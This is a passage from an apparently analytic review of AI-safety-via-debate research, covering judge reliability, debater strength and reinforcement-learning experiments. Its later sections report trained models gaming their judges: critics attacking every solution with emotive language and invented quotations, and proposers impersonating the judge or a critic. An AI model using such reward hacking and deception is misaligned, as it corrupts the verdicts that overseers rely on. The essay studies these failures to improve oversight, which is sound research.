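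Even if the trend doesn't reverse, it must be extrapolated a long way to reach near-perfect judging. Suppose Arnesen and colleagues' four-point gain in judge accuracy was a rise from 75% to 79%, over about 270 rating points. If the log-odds kept rising at the same rate, the debaters would need roughly another 3,900 points before the judge reached 99%. That is far outside any range in which such ratings mean much.

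There are precedents for a reversal of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments that used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of human raters and optimised language models against an imperfect substitute for it. The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for the family of training methods that Arnesen and colleagues adapted. If d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, the gain in the gold-standard score follows d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants. The gain peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

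That curve flattens well before it falls, so researchers might get some warning, which they wouldn't in the invented example. Those models also had no opponent to expose their tricks, which makes the experiments closer to consultancy than to debate. The experiments show that early gains can precede losses, but they didn't test whether an opponent would prevent the losses. Kenton and colleagues test this more directly by tracking whether the judge's performance falls as debaters train.

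Rhetoric that works equally well for true and false answers could reverse the trend. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or an early framing meant to anchor the judge's opinion. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four had a statistically significant effect by itself.

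This is a problem for the premise that judges are reliable, but it doesn't show that stronger debaters would make judges worse. Liu and colleagues kept only the debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six language models. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain version, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or the jargon. If both debaters used such devices equally well, the effects would largely cancel out. For the trend to reverse, the devices would have to help false answers more than true ones.

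### How far the trend should move a reader

The trend bears mainly on the reliable-judge premise. If these debaters could easily have exploited their judges' errors, optimising them to win should have made the judges less accurate, but it didn't. This evidence is indirect, because the judges ruled on whole debates and not on the small final claims that the premise is about.

The trend has much less bearing on the other four premises. A quotation from a short story is about the easiest kind of step to check, so we learn little from the experiments about harder ones. Nobody broke an argument down repeatedly into smaller claims, so stability remains untested. The judges read full transcripts, unlike the judge in the 2018 proposal. A rising curve also can't show that the debaters are near an equilibrium, since it suggests they have more to learn.

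Together, the rise and the contrast with double consultancy seem to justify a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of the reliable-judge premise, though this is perhaps a little generous. If a reader initially gives each of the five premises a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 17%. A ratio of 2 raises the judge premise from 70% to 82%, and the chance that all five hold from 17% to 20%. Even certainty that the judge is reliable would raise the chance that all five hold to only 24%.

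## What happens when the judge sees what the debaters see

Most of the evidence that stronger debaters help judges comes from debates about stories hidden from the judge, where the right quotation may be all the judge needs. In the arithmetic example, the judge can see all eight numbers but can't add them all, and Bob helps by steering it to the two it needs to add. The theorems are about this kind of help, where the judge can't do the reasoning alone.

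Experimenters can test the theory by showing the judge everything the debaters see and using a judge that is less capable at the task than the debaters. The theory's assumptions that the steps of an argument can be checked and that the judge is reliable then matter much more. The judge can also ignore the debaters and answer the question itself, so debate has to do better than the judge working alone, which is a harder test than beating consultancy.

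Debate can pass this test only if the judge's ability falls within a certain range. If the question is the sum of eight numbers, a judge who can add them all doesn't need the debaters, while one who can't add even two will get the last step wrong however well they argue.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the trade-off for experimenters. Hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact, but represents only one of the ways an AI system might surpass its supervisor. Using a weaker model as the judge may represent more of these ways, but that model may be too weak to follow the arguments, which would make its verdicts a very noisy training signal.

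### Nine tests and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing tests and reduced each question to a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. In three of the tests, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These six covered subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and very difficult science, and one included images.

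The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, and they argued for three rounds. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models. Debate beat consultancy, the weaker baseline, in every type of test. In the five text-only tests with nothing hidden, debate compared with the judge working alone as follows:

| Judge | Effect of debate on accuracy, compared with the judge alone |
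|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | lower |
| GPT-3.5 | higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | lower |

In the test with images, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

This pattern fits the idea that debate helps only judges of middling ability. But even for those judges the benefit was small or absent, and one result at p = 0.037 among several comparisons is weak evidence. Debate did help most judges when the article was hidden from them, but every judge did best when it read the article itself.

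The results cast some doubt on the premises that a debate's steps can be checked and that its judge is reliable, although accuracy alone can't show which premise failed. Kenton and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions directly and probably give them little practice at judging debates, so a judge with some training in judging might do better.

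They also found that asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. The researchers suspect weak judges preferred their own reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning. If so, the judges saw good arguments but couldn't tell they were good.

### Debater strength without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strengths. In the tests with hidden articles, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. In the tests without hidden articles, both the ratings and the judges' accuracy varied much less between debaters.

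All five debaters did better when they defended the right answer, especially when nothing was hidden from the judge. But in those tests the advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's strength, whereas it had in the study by Khan and colleagues. This may be because a judge who can see the whole question forms its own opinion, which gives the true side an advantage that has little to do with the debating.

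Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect weakly positive for debate and warn that the earlier trend may not generalise well beyond QuALITY. But their own test was limited, because each debater gave only an opening argument and the main judge was at least as strong as every debater. Results with a weaker judge were somewhat similar.

### Letting the model choose its answer

In the same study, Kenton and colleagues looked at open debate, in which one debater chooses which answer to defend and the other has to oppose it. Compared with assigning sides, this is closer to the 2018 proposal, to prover-estimator debate, and to how developers would use debate in training, where they would reward a model for answers it had chosen.

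Kenton and colleagues reused their existing debates for this. They looked up which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly, and treated the debater arguing for that answer as having chosen it. They did the same for consultancy.

In open consultancy, the judge was about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but it also rejected right answers a little more often. Overall, open debate was no more accurate than open consultancy, and in the tests with hidden articles it was less accurate.

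That sounds like a poor result for debate, but for training, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue, what matters is how much more reward a model gets for being right. Here is an invented example in which the model chooses the right answer 90% of the time:

| | Judge accepts a right answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer | Correct verdicts | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 82% | none |
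| open debate | 80% | 50% | 77% | 30 points |

The consultancy judge gives more correct verdicts only because the model is usually right, and training on those verdicts would teach the model nothing about the truth. The debate judge still rewards honesty, despite making more mistakes.

So open debate supports the reliable-judge premise better than the comparison with the judge alone does. But it leaves a large gap, because the model defended answers it gave when asked directly, and nobody had trained it to look for wrong answers that would win. A judge that copes with honest mistakes may still fail against a debater that chooses its falsehoods strategically.

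### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues had the proposer write a complete solution instead of choosing between two answers. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test in which the solver must produce a grid that exactly matches a hidden target. A critic read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. After both models gave two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

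Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting every solution. The F1 score for correct solutions combines how often the judge is right when it calls a solution correct and what share of the correct solutions it recognises. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

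| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4, not significant |
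| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2, not significant |

In the three pairings where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 points. The share of correct solutions that the judge rejected hardly changed. This improvement is useful for training, because accepting an incorrect solution rewards the model for being wrong.

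Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two requirements. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is on its own, and the judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. The gpt-oss judge also checked solutions itself less often once it heard a critic, doing so in 16–31% of its correct verdicts in debate, compared with 67–82% in consultancy.

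Models were better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings. Debate made no difference in two of those pairings, so this advantage alone isn't enough for debate to make a difference.

The evidence is better for the first part of the condition than for the second. In the pairings that benefited, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. The judge may have checked the critic's claims and found most of them correct, but a judge who just copied the critic would get the same score. The figures on checking don't show which happened, because they cover only correct verdicts.

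Later figures for the larger Qwen pairing suggest that the judge often copied the critic. On the programming problems, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was about 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop must come from the critic making its mistakes on harder problems. Still, the judge did worse than a coin toss when the critic was wrong, so it isn't very reliable.

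The study supports the premise that steps can be checked, at least for fairly capable models on tasks with concrete evidence. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, or point to a place where a puzzle's rule doesn't fit, and the judge can check the claim. The study gives less support to the premise that the judge is reliable, and five pairings are too few to show that the condition holds generally.

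### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the critic's opening argument. Macro-F1 didn't measurably change in the pairings that had benefited, and 94–99% of individual verdicts stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues similarly found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one.

The theorems rely on extra rounds mostly when an argument is too long for the judge to read. The judges in these experiments could read everything, so further rounds could add little, and the debaters hadn't been trained to use them. The experiments therefore don't support this part of the theory, but they aren't a good test of it either. A better test would use a program too long for the judge to read.

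### Two objections from other researchers

After the study appeared, one objection was that macro-F1 might favour debate only because judges accept fewer solutions there than in consultancy. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the judge guesses at random. If it accepts half of them, its macro-F1 is 0.50, but if it accepts 90%, its macro-F1 is about 0.40. Since judges tend to accept more in consultancy, debate could score higher even if the judges in both settings were guessing.

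The team replied that, on the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge accepted 79% of solutions after debates and 86% after consultancies. Guessing at those two rates would produce a difference of about one point, but they found fourteen. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that guesses gets 50% on this measure regardless of how many solutions it accepts. Debate raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points in the three pairings that had benefited, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the result.

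The other objection was that this isn't debate. The critic thinks the problem through and states its conclusion, which makes it more like an extra grader than an opponent. The team accepted that the set-up is not adversarial and said they wanted to train models both in this game and in the version with opposed rewards.

This concession matters more than the question about the metric. The theory is about what happens when a debater could win by lying. These critics had no incentive to lie, because the experimenters neither rewarded them for winning nor told them which side to take. The results therefore show that a weak judge can sometimes make good use of an honest expert, but not that honesty would survive competition. The protocol also differs from the one in the theorems.

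### Models that may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) think the adversarial format is itself the problem. They used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In their version of standard debate, each model has to keep defending its first answer. Weaker judges were right only 49.2% of the time, which is about chance.

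In the alternative method, the models look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a premise or a step in the reasoning, and either model may adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method.

The judges may have contributed very little to the improvement. As an invented example, suppose the two models end up agreeing on the right answer in 50% of cases and on the wrong one in 25%. If the judge accepts every answer they agree on and tosses a coin in the remaining 25%, its accuracy will be 62.5% without it contributing anything. Jiang and colleagues themselves prove that accuracy depends mainly on the two models when they usually reach agreement.

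They also assume that the models are honestly trying to find the truth, and they accept that a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods. So their method may be a good way to get better answers from honest models, but it doesn't do what debate is meant to do. The 49.2% result is more relevant because it suggests that weak judges got no useful help from debates between stronger models on very hard questions. This counts against the assumption that the steps can be checked, the assumption that the judge is reliable, or both.

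### People as judges

The results with people are somewhat more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people, each in one of five conditions. They chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

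In the main debate condition, 41.3% of people chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% chose it afterwards (p = 0.028). With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement from 41% to 58% is a little misleading. It comes from 92 people whose accuracy happened to start below 50%. If they had learned nothing and guessed again, we would expect their accuracy to rise to about 50%, which would account for roughly nine of the sixteen points. Their final score of 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. Debate may well have helped, but the result is much less certain than the size of the improvement suggests.

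For model judges, debate had no consistent effect. The table compares accuracy before and after a debate for people and for models that had received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
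| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The study's title is about improvement, and people did improve the most. But after the debate, every proprietary model in the table was still far more accurate than people. Those models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had much less room to improve.

The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from nearly three quarters to slightly below chance. The other two small open models also became less accurate. Debate led these judges to abandon correct answers they already had. This fits the earlier result for Gemma 7B and casts doubt on the premise that judges are reliable, at least for weak models.

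The experimenters also told some models to start from a false belief about the topic, to see whether debate could correct it. Half of the judges started from the true belief and half from the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to stay in character and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and nobody knows how much each instruction affected each model's answers.

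### Judges with strong beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judge related factual claims, such as the claim that cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It had reference sources to cite, so the judges still depended on it for some information.

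Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the advantage was only 4.7 points and wasn't statistically significant.

The debates helped people with mainstream views and sceptics by the same amount, about seven points. The difference between the groups came from consultancy, which made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The equal gains from debate support the reliable-judge premise in one respect, since strong beliefs don't necessarily stop a judge from learning something. But judges who were wrong in 30% of cases are still far from reliable.

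Model judges did at least as well as people in this study. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debates, about the same as the human judges. It reached 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave it the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and showed this information to the debaters.

### Just trusting the model

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a third study of people, used a more demanding comparison, in which judges could rely on an AI system that was usually right. This is closer to how people use these systems. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5, whose own answers were right 75% of the time. People who talked to it freely were right 69% of the time. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

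The main experiment shows a problem that debate would have to overcome, though it didn't involve debate itself. The 106 participants saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. They knew that the model was usually right. They spent about 20 minutes per question researching the answer online, and half of them had a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check it.

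The list didn't help. Accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it, again about the same as trusting the model. People also became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. An opponent in a debate is supposed to supply that contradicting evidence, so a longer debate might have worked better than the list. Recchia and colleagues say that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

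They also write that they know of no public test in which any method of this kind beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. The studies with positive human results don't fill this gap, because their consultants defended assigned answers, about half of which were wrong. A fairer test would let the AI system choose its answer and measure whether an opponent helps people notice when that answer is wrong. Elasky and colleagues ran this comparison, but only with model judges.

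### Human and model judges

When the story was hidden from the judges, human judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, both in Michael and colleagues' study with human debaters and in Khan and colleagues' study with GPT-4-Turbo debaters. When nothing is hidden from the judge, the results for human judges are weaker but still mostly positive, while those for model judges range from clear gains to large losses.

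However, these studies gave human and model judges different tasks. People judged claims about facts they mostly couldn't verify, and debate may have helped them simply by supplying information. Only the model judges had to assess programs, puzzles and mathematical reasoning, which are closer to the problems in the theorems. The main exception is the physics debates at OpenAI in 2019, which produced no accuracy figures. So we have very little measured evidence on whether debate helps people judge reasoning they can see but can't follow alone.

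This matters for training, because reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can easily supply. Most training runs therefore use model judges, for which the evidence is less consistent. These results suggest choosing the judge carefully and measuring its accuracy without a debate before training begins, since a judge that is too weak may reward wrong answers more often after a debate than before it. Fine-tuning a judge on human verdicts, as the New York University group did for the story debates, might help, but a model trained to imitate people would probably pick up their biases too.

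## What reinforcement learning on debate does to honesty

Testing a judge before training shows how it handles the arguments debaters make at that stage, but training changes those arguments. Training reinforces whatever earns a debater good verdicts, so over time the debater may find weaknesses in the judge that a prompted debater would never have come across. Three teams published experiments on this in 2026. Two trained debaters with reinforcement learning, and the third imitated training by selecting the best of many samples.

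In all three studies, a proposer writes its own answer and a critic attacks it. Training can therefore change how often the proposer is right, how often the judge's verdict is right, and how truthful the critic is. These did not all improve together.

### How a proposer can learn from a bad judge

As in open debate, a judge who makes many mistakes can still give the proposer more reward for right answers than for wrong ones. Here is an invented example in which 80% of the proposer's answers are right:

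| Critic | Judge accepts a right answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer | Correct verdicts | Gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 90% | 50% | 82% | 40 points |
| harsh | 40% | 5% | 51% | 35 points |
| unbeatable | 2% | 2% | 21% | none |

The harsh critic gets the judge to reject most right answers, and the verdicts are about as accurate as coin tosses. But the judge rejects wrong answers even more often, so the proposer gains almost as much from being right as it did before. The unbeatable critic wins whether the answer is right or wrong, so the proposer can't learn anything from the verdicts.

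Arcadia Alignment, a research group that ran one of the three studies, also argues that the judge only has to be informative on average, much as an imperfect reward model can still improve a language model in ordinary training.

### A critic that attacks everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on the harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. In the shorter debates, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer ones, the proposer then defended its solution and the critic replied again. The team also trained one proposer without a critic, a setup they call consultancy, and another on the true answers. They expected consultancy to give the worst results and training on the true answers to give the best.

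The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both kinds of debate led to higher final accuracy than consultancy but lower than training on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B was the judge, the results of the four methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge was almost always right from the start.

But after about 50 training steps of the longer debates, the weak judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it started rejecting correct solutions. Wells and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a real mistake. In the longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the final speech. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and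 smaller.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, and nothing rewards it for being honest about a correct one. It also speaks last, so the proposer can't answer its final accusation. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless attack, or having both sides give their closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would fix the problem or only lead the critic to subtler versions of it.

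The results come from a single random seed. The team also acknowledges that it was partly aiming for a positive result, worked harder on the prompts for debate than for consultancy, and ran too few comparisons to show which parts of the game helped. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were too easy for these models, and think this is why the team handicapped the debaters by limiting each response to 768 tokens. The gain over consultancy is therefore tentative. The critic's behaviour is better supported, because it appeared with both judges and is visible in the transcripts.

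### A larger run

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and more capable models. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 67% of the validation problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

When the proposer trained without a critic, its accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to hack the judge by adopting an authoritative tone, declaring problems flawed, and adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The impersonation appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

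With a critic, the proposer's accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and then stayed close to it:

| Training method | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| true answers | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Training on the true answers beats training on the judge's verdicts by 4.7 points, and debate recovers 2.1 of those points, or 45%. That share is quite uncertain because it is a ratio of two small differences. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66% if the peak for the true answers were at the lower end of its interval instead.

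Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. That seems too confident as a general claim about debate, because the comparison combines runs from several groups of experiments and uses only one private problem set and one pair of models.

They consider the stability more important than the two-point advantage, which seems right. Comparing peaks favors the method without a critic, because it assumes that developers know when to stop training. The researchers could find the peak here only because they had the answers. On a task without known answers, developers would probably train past the peak without noticing, and debate would then have a much larger advantage.

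The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when the verdicts carry no information about the answer. A judge that accepts everything scores 0 even if most answers are right. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. So with a critic, the judge kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas the weak judge in the study by Wells and colleagues lost much of it.

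Debate was slower, though, because only half of each training batch went to the proposer's solutions and the team had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable.

They also tried two ways of stopping the hacking without an opponent, and both did worse than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Asking the proposer to number its steps, which should make them easier to check, lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly.

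### The limit on the critic's words

Debate's success in this study depended on keeping the critic's speeches short. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks. The judge favoured length, so the critic soon won almost every debate, like the unbeatable critic in the invented example. Kenton and colleagues report in their announcement that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed during training.

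The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them. The limits did not apply to the critic's private thinking. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy held up.

The 2018 proposal includes short statements, so a word limit is consistent with the theory. But in the theorems, the judge decides correctly however long the speeches are. Here the developers had to find a limit that this judge could handle, and they could tell when they had found it because they knew the answers. Someone training a model on open-ended research couldn't check the limit this way.

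### What the critics learned to say

In one prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and criticising only flaws that matter. In another, they told it to make the strongest case against the solution. The critics behaved identically after training. They often conceded that a solution was right early in training but rarely did so by the end.

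Some of what the trained critics learned was useful. They pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, and this convinced the judge. They also complained about ambiguous wording in the problem, which occasionally won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

The critic was much less truthful when the judge was weaker. In one set of runs, the team prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic then relied mainly on bluffing, which easily swayed the judge. It invented quotations, accused the proposer of misreading the question, and used capitals and bold type for emphasis.

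Training also overrode instructions to give wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give incorrect final answers, and at first it did, sometimes revealing that it was supposed to. After training, it solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. In the runs without a critic, unlearning the instruction took roughly a fifth of the training steps. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

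Instructing the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion had a more lasting effect. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, which made the judge's verdicts worse. Even so, the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without such instructions.

This is encouraging for the proposer's answers, but as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than a goal a model has learned in training. The reward also explains both results with instructions, since it led the proposer to ignore an instruction to be wrong and the critic to ignore one to be honest.

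Perhaps the critic bluffed because it couldn't tell whether the solution was right. To test this, the team trained critics on fixed solutions, using the true answers. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was correct learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the true verdict improved very slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

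This experiment seems more worrying for the theory than the bluffing does. The 2018 proposal's central claim is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and here a critic that could learn to recognise the truth had trouble conveying it. The experiment doesn't test that claim directly, because the critic also had to defend correct solutions, which it never has to do in an ordinary debate. But if honest persuasion is hard to learn and bluffing is easy, training will tend to produce bluffing first.

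### Whether the critic has to learn

Arcadia Alignment asked whether training the critic is worth it at all. They used best-of-N selection, which let them vary the pressure on the proposer and the critic separately. For each question:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 attacks on each. In debates with a rebuttal, the proposer then writes 20 replies to each attack.
2. The judge gives each finished debate a probability that the solution is correct.
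3. A stronger critic is one that puts more weight on the attacks that lower this probability the most. Each solution gets the score it can expect against that critic.
4. A stronger proposer puts more weight on the solutions with the highest scores.

If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best), best-of-n selects the one ranked r with probability (r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ. The top solution has a 2% chance when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The researchers then check how often the selected solutions are correct. This costs about $500 a question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, so the main results cover only 28 questions, on programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean.

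Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest made programming answers less accurate (judge hacking) but improved puzzle answers by about 20 points. Adding a critic helped overall and reduced judge hacking in programming and Lean.

Strengthening the critic made no measurable difference. A critic that simply followed its prompt did about as well as one that chose its best attack out of ten. A member of the group later found that when more critiques were sampled, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary ones helped a lot, while concentrating on the most damaging ones added almost nothing, except in programming debates with a rebuttal.

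This null result is far from conclusive, because the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger and a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The group says that harder questions or more pressure on the proposer might reveal one. The debaters also couldn't reason privately before they spoke, so a critic would often raise several supposed flaws, realise they weren't flaws, and find a real one only after the judge had stopped trusting the critic.

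A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, which the group attributes to the critic's ability to work out a concrete input on which the program fails. In their main example, a random-walk puzzle, the program uses a formula for the average number of steps needed to visit every point. A weak critic finds no counterexample, and the judge gives the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critic calculates that the answer for one centre and two end points should be 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate drops to zero.

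The formula is wrong, but so is the critic. The first step always reaches an end point, and getting from there to the other one takes four steps on average, so the answer is 5. The weak critic found no problem because it had miscalculated the same case and got 6. So the judge reached the right verdict because of a false statement. This would count as a success for debate only in a study that recorded the verdict without checking the critic's claims.

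Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about fixed critics. In preliminary experiments, training a proposer against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They conclude that the proposer and critic have to train together.

The most plausible explanation for the different results is that the two studies applied different kinds of optimization pressure. Under best-of-N, a model can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on thousands of others, as the proposer did with impersonation in the longer training runs. A fixed critic could therefore be good enough under best-of-N, while a proposer trained for longer could learn to exploit it. Differences between the critics or the tasks might also explain the results. Running long reinforcement learning twice with the same critic model, fixed in one run and learning in the other, could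 settle the question.

The answer matters because the theory's guarantee depends on competition. If a fixed critic produces all the benefit, debate might still be a good training method, but its success would have little to do with the equilibrium that the theorems describe.

### Extra rounds

All three studies also varied the number of speeches:

| Study | What the extra speeches were | Effect |
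|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues | a defence by the proposer and a second attack by the critic | still better than consultancy with the weak judge, but the critic learned to change sides in its last speech |
| Arcadia Alignment | a rebuttal by the proposer | more accurate answers in programming and puzzles, less accurate in Lean |
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | a rebuttal by the proposer | no advantage |
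| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | a rebuttal by the proposer | better verdicts and more accurate answers |

The results for the weakened judge fit the theory best. Extra rounds should help most when the judge can't settle the question alone, and Kenton and colleagues found this. Debates with a rebuttal under the weakened judge trained the proposer almost as well as debates without one under the standard judge. When Khan and colleagues prompted debaters instead of training them, weak judges became less accurate as debates went on, so training may be why the extra round helped.

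With the rebuttal, the judge went back to examining mathematical details, even though the debate didn't become more honest in tone. The proposer answered the critic's bluffs with capitals, bold type and accusations of its own.

It is also unclear whether the benefit came from the extra round or from the change in who spoke last. Wells and colleagues had identified the critic's last word as an unfair advantage, and adding a rebuttal gives the last word to the proposer instead. But the critic also had the last word in Kenton and colleagues' main runs, and their standard judge remained stable. So giving the critic the last word does not by itself make debate fail when the judge is reasonably capable and the critic has to be brief.

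Arcadia Alignment checked whether debate helped only because the models produced more text by giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better in programming and puzzles. In Lean, the extra thinking did better, and the rebuttal made the judge more willing to accept proofs that didn't work.

Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts in prompted debates. Their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, cautions that rebuttals may still have value in training, and the result with the weakened judge supports that caution.

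Like the prompted debates, these runs don't test the main reason the theorems need many rounds, because the judge could read the whole solution and each extra speech only replied to the previous one.

### Biased judges and juries

The theorems treat the judge's final answers as correct, so they need extending to cover judges with systematic biases. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) sketches one way to model such judges. The judge starts with beliefs about how likely each possible state of the world is and updates them correctly after hearing evidence. A biased judge updates the same way but starts from the wrong beliefs.

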